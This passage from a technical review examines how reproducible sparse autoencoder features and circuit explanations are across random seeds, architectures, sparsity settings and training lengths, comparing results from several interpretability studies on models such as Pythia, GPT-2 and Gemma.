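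In a test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an autoencoder limited to 5 active features had a mean squared error of 2.73. The true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so a researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simple case that the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss when the limit is too low, so more training or a different seed cannot solve this problem.

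Where they trained several seeds, they measured how much the vectors within each dictionary overlap, not how well the dictionaries agree across seeds. Their theorem implies that training leads away from the truth wherever it starts, but different runs could still end in different places. The runs seem likely to share errors, because the errors follow the correlations between features, which are the same for every seed.

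Song and colleagues also tested wrong values of k on synthetic data, with 40 true features of which 8 were active. Recovery was highest at k = 8, fell sharply below it and declined slowly above it. They plotted recovery but not agreement for this experiment, and their advice about agreement is not entirely consistent. In the main text, they expect agreement to fall when k is too low or too high, which would make it a good guide to the right value. In the appendix, they warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too low.

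Results from real activations are consistent with the warning but do not confirm it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256, after training on a billion tokens. Choosing k by stability would therefore favour k = 64. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right k is around 200 for the layers they studied in two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Near that value, the overlap between vectors begins to rise steeply as k falls, and small groups of features are best at predicting labelled concepts. If the right k were similar for the network in the stability study, the most stable setting would be one that mixes features together. But the right k may differ between networks, and k = 256 may also be too high and produce the near-duplicates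 that Song and colleagues describe.

**Feature absorption** is a related error that occurs when one feature implies another. In the earlier example of "jazz" and "music", an autoencoder can add the music vector to the jazz vector and leave the music feature off for texts about jazz, even though they are also about music. The reconstruction is the same with one fewer active feature, so any pressure towards sparsity favours this change. Since that pressure is the same for every seed, one would expect many runs to make the same error. Song and colleagues, however, list absorption among the ways runs come to differ, which could happen if some runs absorb a feature and others do not. Neither they nor Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how often different seeds absorb the same features.

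### Listing every explanation of a small network

In the synthetic tests, the researchers build in the correct dictionary themselves. Circuit researchers can similarly use a tool called Tracr to compile a known program into a network's weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary networks small enough to search exhaustively, to find out how many explanations would pass the field's usual tests perfectly.

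Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

One approach is to find circuits first and then interpret them. Researchers removed everything outside each possible circuit in turn and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to interpret each of these as a sequence of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by looking for a gate that matched each neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

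The other way starts from an algorithm. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and searched for ways to assign their intermediate results to groups of neurons. To test each assignment, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked whether the outputs still matched. They found 159 minimal assignments that passed every time. Both algorithms had at least one, so this test could not determine which algorithm the network uses.

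As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in these larger experiments the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

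Some of these explanations may differ only trivially. If a circuit computes XOR perfectly, adding a connection that never affects the answer produces another perfect circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity, such as preferring the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more neuron than an entirely different one.

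It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger networks or to networks trained on several tasks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

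Suppose a program checks the XOR network's circuits in a fixed order and stops at the first perfect one. It will return the same circuit on every run, with a Jaccard index of 1. If someone reverses the order, the program will probably return a different circuit, but again the same one on every run. A second program that picks one of the 85 perfect circuits at random would repeat its previous answer only about once in 85 runs, although its circuits are just as accurate. The difference in stability comes entirely from how the programs choose, so it gives no reason to believe the first program's circuit over the other 84.

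### Random weights as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an interpretability method should not find a learned mechanism in it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomised weights. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text.

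The predictions were about as good for the randomised networks as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. They were little better than chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared. This suggests that much of the structure comes from the text and survives the random weights. The features still differed. Those in the randomised networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words), and they did not become more abstract in later layers as those in the trained networks did.

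If two autoencoders with different seeds agreed on a random network, they would probably be agreeing about such tokens. The shared features would reflect something stable in the data, which is what Song and colleagues hope to learn from features that reappear, but they would not be evidence of anything the network had learned. A useful comparison would therefore train autoencoders with several seeds on a trained network and several more on a randomised copy. If agreement were 0.8 on the trained network and 0.7 on the random one, most of the agreement on the trained network could be explained without learning.

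Heap and colleagues did not match features between seeds. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides the closest evidence, comparing autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m with others trained on a randomised version of it. Their similarity was low, and lower than that between separate autoencoders trained on the original network. So the features that autoencoders share on the trained network are not simply those of a random one. The comparison does not show how well two seeds would agree on the same random network, which is the baseline it needs.

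Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised the autoencoder, fixing its dictionary vectors at random values and training only the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B. These autoencoders were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% of the variance in one comparison where a fully trained version explained 85%. But both kinds scored 0.70 at one sparsity level in a test of how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Two such dictionaries with different seeds would agree only by chance, because their vectors never move from their random starting values. Comparing seeds would therefore reveal a problem that the concept test did not detect.

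## Retraining a sparse autoencoder with a new random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M to find out how much the learned dictionary depends on the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens, with only the seed changed. Two of these autoencoders shared 42% of their features.

*How Small Can We Go?* (2026) found that retraining with the same seed and data reproduced every feature exactly. With a new seed, on GPT-2 small, only 23% of features had a counterpart whose activations on new text correlated with theirs above 0.9. The autoencoders were trained on only 20 million tokens, which probably lowered that figure. Excluding features active on fewer than 0.1% of tokens probably raised it, because rare features are usually the least stable.

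### From two runs to nine

The 42% figure depends on Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires a feature to match in both the encoder and the decoder. This rule is cautious because the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder's vectors, but the two diverge during training. The average cosine is 0.72 for features that have the same counterpart in the encoder and decoder, and 0.33 for those that have different ones. An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, justifies the cut-off of 0.7 on the grounds that it excludes over 99% of the features with different counterparts.

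The blog post gives a higher figure, 53%, for two runs with the same layer, dictionary size and amount of text. Neither the post nor the paper explains why the figure later fell to 42%. The exact percentage is therefore less certain than the general finding that about half or more of the features have no close counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how easily they reappear, with some turning up in nearly every run and others in almost none.

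The share of features unique to one run falls only slowly as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose found that this decline fits a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that reaches zero. By their rule, the nine dictionaries contain about 100,000 features that occur only once, three times as many as a single dictionary can hold. The runs still have some of what these features represent in common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that unstable features together span subspaces that reappear across runs.

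### Features that make sense but do not reappear

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unshared features were noise, using the same kind of description test as Heap and colleagues. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 examples per feature and had it predict whether each of 200 other texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The unshared features scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter of them scored above 0.8.

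Features found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. For example, one feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The counterpart assigned to it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose chose examples with high scores in one run and low scores in the other, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are.

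A clear description is thus a poor guide to whether a feature will reappear, and a single run misses many features that people could understand. Some researchers hope to list every feature of a network and use the list to check safety properties, such as that the network will never lie. However, a deception feature missing from one dictionary might still appear in a dictionary trained with another seed.

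### Dictionary size, sparsity and training length

Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, and only 30% of the features were common to two seeds. They used the same ratio of features to activation dimensions for every network they compared, so the ratio cannot explain the lower overlap. But the network and the dictionary both grew, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

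Other experiments varied the dictionary size on a single network. Peng and colleagues found matches across seeds for 91.8% of features in dictionaries of 512, 87.0% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54.5% in dictionaries of 32,768, although the largest also had twice as many active features per input. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a dictionary of only 15 features to classify a language model's reasoning steps. Across five seeds, 93.3% of the features, equivalent to 14 of the 15, matched with a cosine above 0.7. Because the dictionary is so small, this result is weak evidence about dictionaries with thousands of entries.

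On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also found that a larger k reduced the overlap between seeds and longer training increased it. The overlap was almost constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

The EleutherAI post treats feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one on some inputs, as a likely cause of the disagreement between seeds. In the later paper, Paulo and Belrose argue that it is not the main cause. Absorption gets worse with fewer active features and with longer training, yet both changes made the seeds agree more. Only dictionary size moves absorption and disagreement in the same direction. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own autoencoders, but they caution that the existing test may not detect it in the output of MLP blocks.

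### Runs that secretly share a seed

An experiment can overstate agreement if its runs start from the same weights. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, a large public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind, and reported good results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and concluded that the good matches probably depend on this.

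A shared seed matters even though the autoencoders trained on different layers. Feature 500 in one dictionary starts out pointing in the same direction as feature 500 in the next. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, because each layer only adds to a running sum called the residual stream. The two features may stay close throughout training, whereas features with independent starting points might have settled on different directions. Finding out how much of the match comes from the network would require retraining one layer's autoencoder with a new seed.

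The same problem probably affects *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), which compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It prints three examples of matched features, two of which have the same index number in both dictionaries. With at least 16,384 features, this would almost never happen by chance, so the runs very likely had the same starting weights. The study is useful for learning how agreement depends on the amount of data and the matching rule, but its percentages may be higher than those for independent seeds.

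### A mean agreement of 0.80

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the published version of their earlier position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion than Paulo and Belrose. They also used Pythia-160M, but trained their autoencoders on the residual stream after layer 8, with 16,384 features and 500 million tokens. They compared seven architectures with three seeds each, and repeated the comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 features and two seeds. The scores below are mean cosine similarities under the best one-to-one pairing of decoder vectors (PW-MCC).

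| Architecture | How it keeps most features inactive | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest features on each input | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest features across a batch of inputs | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | Computes whether a feature is active separately from its strength | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | As BatchTopK, with smaller dictionaries nested in larger ones | 0.63 | 0.58 |
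| P-Anneal | Changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | Sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | Penalises the sum of the strengths (L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues summarise the TopK result as about 0.80. They regard it as evidence of approximate agreement rather than confirmation of the uniqueness theorem, because they cannot check whether real activations meet the theorem's conditions.

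Agreement depends strongly on how often a feature is active. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the 127 rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had a mean cosine of 0.51. The 33 most frequent, active more than 26,700 times per million, averaged 0.96. The largest group, about 10,000 features of medium frequency, averaged 0.84. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the most frequent features had counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest in none, but many features without a counterpart were active more often than typical shared ones.

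Song and colleagues also tested whether a high cosine means that two features represent the same concept. GPT-4.1 described each feature in a matched pair, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. There were only 20 pairs per group, and the same model wrote and rated the descriptions. Still, the results suggest that Paulo and Belrose's unshared features mostly represent different concepts, rather than the same concepts in slightly different directions.

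The score of 0.80 is also a best case, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest agreement. They chose the setting using the same three seeds they used for the final score, which tends to inflate the score, although the effect is probably small with only six values of k to choose from. A bigger concern is that the best k for TopK on Pythia-160M was 20, the lowest they tried, so the search may have favoured the shared errors that too low a k can cause. On Gemma-2-2B the best k was 80, well inside the range of 20 to 640.

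### How 0.80 and 42% fit together

Both numbers describe TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, but they measure different quantities. Song and colleagues average the cosines of all the pairs, so a pair at 0.69 contributes almost as much as one at 0.71. Paulo and Belrose count only the pairs above a threshold, which excludes the pair at 0.69. They also require the encoder to agree, which Song and colleagues do not consider.

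Studies that report both the mean similarity and the share of features that match show that the two can differ widely. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares ten pairs of autoencoders trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The mean matched cosine of the decoder vectors was 0.41, but only 1% of features had a match of at least 0.7. When compared by activations, about 29% of features had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.7. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of 5 million with 500 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK dictionaries had a mean cosine of 0.45. Matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same counterpart for 67% of features, but only 2.2% met the full matching rule.

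Song and colleagues list the number of pairs at each level of similarity, which allows a rough conversion to Paulo and Belrose's rule. About 83% of the pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and the mean was about 0.82, so at least half must have been above 0.7. Between 50% and 83% of features therefore met the rule's decoder requirement. Adding the encoder requirement would lower that share by an unknown amount, possibly to near 42%.

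The two sets of runs probably do differ in stability as well. The average cosine in Paulo and Belrose's pair of runs must lie between 0.33, the average where encoder and decoder disagree, and 0.72, the average where they agree. Even 0.72 is below Song and colleagues' score, although Paulo and Belrose's average includes encoder cosines. Song and colleagues had half as many features and chose k to increase agreement between runs, both of which should have made their runs more alike. But Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as much text, which should have narrowed the gap.

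### Agreement compared with chance

A mean cosine also needs a baseline, because the best match among thousands of random vectors has a cosine above zero. The 2026 paper *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. In runs with limited computing time, trained on stored activations, the reconstruction error could appear settled while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. If random dictionaries scored 0.150, for instance, the trained ones would have scored no more than about 0.152. A researcher who stopped training when the error levelled off would have had a dictionary that reconstructed the activations well, but its vectors would have matched those from another run hardly better than random vectors do.

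Longer training increased agreement between decoders. Scores on other tests improved more slowly, including whether matched features were active on the same inputs and had the same effects. Two dictionaries can therefore contain similar vectors before their features behave alike.

In a closely related paper, *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained autoencoders on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the agreement between TopK decoders kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It ended at 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline, so random dictionaries would have scored about 0.30.

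This baseline is high because the activations have only 128 dimensions. For Song and colleagues' autoencoders, with 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, the baseline would be roughly 0.15, so their score of 0.80 is more than five times chance. The score of 0.73 covers about 61% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement and the score of 0.80 covers about 76%, a wider gap than the one between the raw scores.

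Liu also describes a case in which agreement rose because features were replaced during training, and not because of anything the autoencoders had learned about the network. Some training procedures periodically replace "dead" features, which are never active, with new vectors. With this procedure, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below that of runs without it. Anyone who measured stability only at epoch 10 would have wrongly concluded that the procedure made dictionaries much more reproducible.

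Ghosh and colleagues found the same gap between reconstruction and agreement when they varied the amount of training data. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens preserved the network's next-word predictions almost as well as training on 500 million. Under the strict rule, 2.2% of features matched the reference with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same features.

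### Whether ReLU or TopK is more stable

Early comparisons of seeds had suggested that dictionaries were quite stable. Braun and colleagues (2024) studied "end-to-end" autoencoders, which learn to preserve the network's final output instead of only the activations at one layer. They compared seeds by averaging the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. Paulo and Belrose cite this work and a study by Leask and colleagues as finding that over 90% of features reappeared between seeds on GPT-2. They point out that these autoencoders had fewer features than their own and used ReLU with an L1 penalty.

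Paulo and Belrose therefore compared architectures themselves and found that ReLU and Gated autoencoders had more features in common across seeds than TopK ones. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK first and standard ReLU last on both of their networks. The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used to compare architectures | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B |
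| Sparsity | Held equal for ReLU and TopK | Chosen separately for each architecture to maximise agreement |
| Score | Share of features above 0.7 in encoder and decoder | Mean cosine of decoder vectors |
| More stable architecture | ReLU | TopK |

The choice of network probably does not explain the conflict. Ghosh and colleagues studied the same networks as Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and used the same software library for training. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, 47% of ReLU features on Gemma-2-2B matched the reference after 50 million tokens, compared with 29% for BatchTopK. On Pythia-160M the figures were 32% and 15%. But the shared starting weights weaken this evidence. A dead feature hardly moves from its starting direction, so it would match its counterpart in the other run if that feature were also dead. This could raise the match rate of whichever architecture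 has more dead features.

The choice of score clearly can reverse the order. Ghosh and colleagues report the share of matched features at three thresholds, and on Qwen3-8B the ranking changes between 0.5 and 0.7:

| Minimum cosine in encoder and decoder | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 18% |

Here BatchTopK has more features with a moderately good counterpart, and ReLU has more with a very close one. An average includes moderate matches while a threshold of 0.7 excludes them, so the same two architectures could produce both Song and colleagues' ranking and Paulo and Belrose's.

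Dead features can also lower an average when the starting weights are independent, because their directions are essentially random. Song and colleagues report that the standard ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries on Pythia-160M had more dead features than the TopK and Gated ones. If half of a dictionary's features were dead and matched at the chance level of 0.15, while the other half matched at 0.80, the mean would be 0.475, almost exactly the standard ReLU score. Song and colleagues do not give the mean for live features alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap dead features explain. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports a low average for ReLU autoencoders, with a mean matched cosine of 0.525 across three seeds for those trained on the image model CLIP.

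Unequal sparsity may be another cause. Standard ReLU scored best on Pythia-160M with the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried, so an even stronger one might have raised its score. ReLU autoencoders can have far more active features than TopK ones. With the weakest penalty in the same range, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B had about 1,290 active features per input, while their BatchTopK versions had 80 or 160. If more active features reduce agreement for ReLU, as they do for TopK, a comparison at unequal sparsity could put ReLU at a disadvantage.

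There are also theoretical reasons to expect TopK to be less stable. Paulo and Belrose suggest that its sudden cut-off makes training harder, since a tiny change in strength can switch a feature on or off. A proof in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to another reason. Suppose all the activations lie along one direction. A feature that points in this direction can rebuild them, but so can two features that tilt away from it by equal angles on opposite sides, because their sideways parts cancel. Two runs might tilt their pairs towards directions that are perpendicular to the original direction and to each other. With a tilt of 60 degrees, the vectors from the two runs would have a cosine of only 0.25, even though both runs had zero error.

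When k is at least 2, all of these solutions have the same TopK loss. An L1 penalty would remove the ambiguity by favouring the single feature, because the tilted pair's strengths add up to twice the single feature's strength. Real activations vary in many directions at once, so this simple case does not establish how much of the disagreement between real TopK runs comes from this ambiguity.

Paulo and Belrose's comparison is the better guide to whether a particular feature will reappear, because it holds sparsity equal and counts close matches. Song and colleagues rank the architectures by the average similarity of whole dictionaries, each at its most stable setting and with dead features included. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to train both architectures with independent seeds on the same activations at the same sparsity, then report both scores for live features only.

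## Which features fail to reappear, and how settings change the rest

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates a reappearance probability for each feature, which scores for a whole dictionary do not show. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to make these estimates. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and k = 64, and all trained on the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. A feature's reappearance probability is the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contain a match for it, using the usual cut-off of 0.7.

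On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, but relatively few features were in the middle of the range. As in Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, many reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller, separate group almost never did. In one table, Gerasimov and colleagues classify 52% of the features as stable (found in at least 95% of runs) and 10% as unstable (found in at most 5%). Another table, for what appears to be the same setting, gives 45% and 8%.

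### What the two groups respond to

To compare the content of the two groups, Gerasimov and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-32B explain each feature, and scored the explanations with the same kind of test as Paulo and Belrose. The share of features with perfect scores was about 4.5 times as high among stable features as among unstable ones. They also counted certain words in the explanations, leaving out those that predicted poorly:

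| Word in the explanation | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, capital letters or punctuation, such as "wr" at the start of words. Stable features more often respond to a phrase, a grammatical role or a group of related meanings, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The difference is clear enough that GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new feature explanations after reading 50 labelled ones from each group.

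The same experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights provides the baseline that earlier comparisons of trained and random networks lacked. On the random network, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, across a wide range of matching thresholds. The trained network's stable features therefore cannot come from the text alone. As in Heap and colleagues' study, explanations of the random network's features could still score highly.

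The conference abstract of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check". The random network supports using it as a null check, a test that a method should fail when there is nothing to find. The case for using it to filter for faithful features is weaker, because an error shared by every run would pass.

### Removing unstable features

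Unstable features contribute less to the reconstruction. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and they reach high strengths less often. To allow for these differences, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one, choosing both at random and repeating each test ten times. Removing the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces), while removing a quarter as many stable features reduced it much more. The result was similar when they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured its next-token prediction.

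These are averages over ordinary text and over random groups of features, so they do not show that a particular rare feature is unimportant. Suppose removing a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 2, a large increase. The average loss then rises by only 0.0002. A feature for something rare but important, such as deception, could look as negligible in this test as the feature for "wr".

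### A shared subspace with different axes

Although unstable features do not reappear individually, the region of activation space that they occupy does. Gerasimov and colleagues first measured its size by effective rank, which is roughly the number of perpendicular directions over which a set of vectors spreads:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of vectors, divided by the sum of all its singular values. Vectors that spread equally over r directions have an effective rank of r. In samples of equal size, the stable features had an effective rank of about 620, the unstable ones about 500, and those that never reappeared about 450. The unstable features therefore spread over fewer directions, but still over more than half of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations.

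Next, they tested whether this region is the same in every run. They took the r main directions of the unstable features in run a and measured how much of the unstable features in run s these directions capture:

‖Pₐ Xₛ‖² / ‖Xₛ‖²

The columns of Xₛ are the unstable vectors of run s, and Pₐ projects them onto the directions from run a. Directions from another run captured almost as much of Xₛ as run s's own directions did. A random r-dimensional subspace would capture r/768 on average, or about half when r is 400, so the agreement between runs is most informative when r is small.

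A second test avoids this problem. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their vectors worked almost as well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7, whereas labelling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

A small example shows how two runs can share a subspace without sharing any features. Suppose the activations spread evenly over a plane. One run learns three vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and the other learns the same three turned by 60°, at 60°, 180° and 300°. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so each run builds a point from the two vectors on either side of it. The point (1.5, 0.87) is

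2 × (vector at 0°) + 1 × (vector at 120°) in the first run

2 × (vector at 60°) + 1 × (vector at 300°) in the second run

Both runs can rebuild every point in the plane exactly from at most two features, and neither has a lower L1 penalty on average. But each vector's nearest match in the other run is 60° away, a cosine of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no features in common. Song and colleagues' matching score, however, ignores the sign of the cosine, so it would pair the vector at 0° with the one at 180° and give these dictionaries a perfect 1.

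The example depends on having few vectors in the plane. If four vectors at right angles are turned by 45°, each has a best cosine of 0.71 with the original four, so all would count as shared. The mismatch can be larger in more dimensions. A set of n + 1 evenly spaced vectors can rebuild any point in n dimensions from at most n of them, and so can the set of their opposites. The best cosine between the two sets is 1/n, or 0.1 in ten dimensions.

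The spark theorem does not apply to such cases, because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper on neural representations, makes the related prediction that the starting weights and the regularisation affect which individual directions a run learns more than which subspace they span. According to the paper, this is because features can be reordered and rescaled, and an approximate freedom in the choice of directions can also remain within a group of features that are active together.

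Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true vectors in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of 8 vectors. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features learned for the other 20 matched the true vectors poorly and had a reappearance probability of about 0.25. However, the subspace these features spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

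The data still contained information about the 20 individual vectors. When only one unstable feature is active, adding the reconstruction error to its vector gives roughly the true vector. Clustering many of these corrected vectors partly recovered the true ones, so the instability was at least partly a failure of the autoencoder and not only a lack of evidence in the data. However, the correction only works if the number of true vectors is known in advance, and retraining the encoder around the corrected features did not improve reconstruction. The experiment shows that a crowded plane can make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues caution that instability in real networks may also have other causes.

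### Concepts with several dimensions

Real networks represent some concepts in more than one dimension. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the days of the week lie on a closed curve in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and that colours and temperatures also form curved shapes. They call these shapes manifolds. Moving an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday changed the network's output smoothly, which suggests that the network uses the shape.

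An autoencoder can represent a manifold in several ways. In capture, as Bhalla and colleagues call it, a small fixed group of features spans the subspace containing the manifold, and the same group is active at every point. In tiling, each feature covers only part of the manifold, such as one day or one decade. Many different sets of features would work in either case, so Bhalla and colleagues expect different starting weights to give "different but equally valid decompositions", as in the example of the plane.

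A study of five types of autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B found a mixed pattern called dilution, in which many partly redundant features cover each manifold. Even with the most useful features selected for each manifold, reconstruction kept improving as the number of features rose well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The experiments varied the architecture, dictionary size and sparsity, so they support the proposed cause of seed dependence without testing it directly.

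If this account is right, comparing runs one feature at a time will exaggerate their disagreement. Bhalla and colleagues suggest grouping features by when they are active. They fit an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to occur together or exclude each other after accounting for the other features. Features that jointly span a manifold tend to occur together, and those that tile it tend to exclude each other. The groups recovered known manifolds for colour and temperature, which cosine similarity between feature vectors failed to separate. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

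### Architecture, layer and training length

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared architectures on the same GPT-2 layer, with independent seeds and nearly equal sparsity:

| Architecture | Active features per input | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
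| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

This supports Paulo and Belrose's finding that ReLU features reappear more often than TopK ones. ReLU remained the most stable at every matching threshold, not just 0.7. Its worse reconstruction at this sparsity does not fully explain its advantage. A ReLU autoencoder with 91 active features and a TopK one with 32 both explained about 86% of the variance, but 76% of the ReLU features were stable, compared with 62% of the TopK features.

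More training does not remove the instability. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in the main TopK setting fell, then levelled off at about 8%.

Dictionary size has no consistent effect on stability. When the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. Stability also varies between layers of the same network. In GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 features, 22% were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10, so a stability figure from one layer is a poor guide to another.

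### Splitting, merging and new features

A larger dictionary also changes what its features represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight ReLU autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They use "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further.

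A test called stitching compared dictionaries of different sizes by adding features from the larger one to the smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the same information is now represented twice. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to harm it. For two Gemma 2 autoencoders the dividing line was about 0.4, so the usual cut-off of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in every network.

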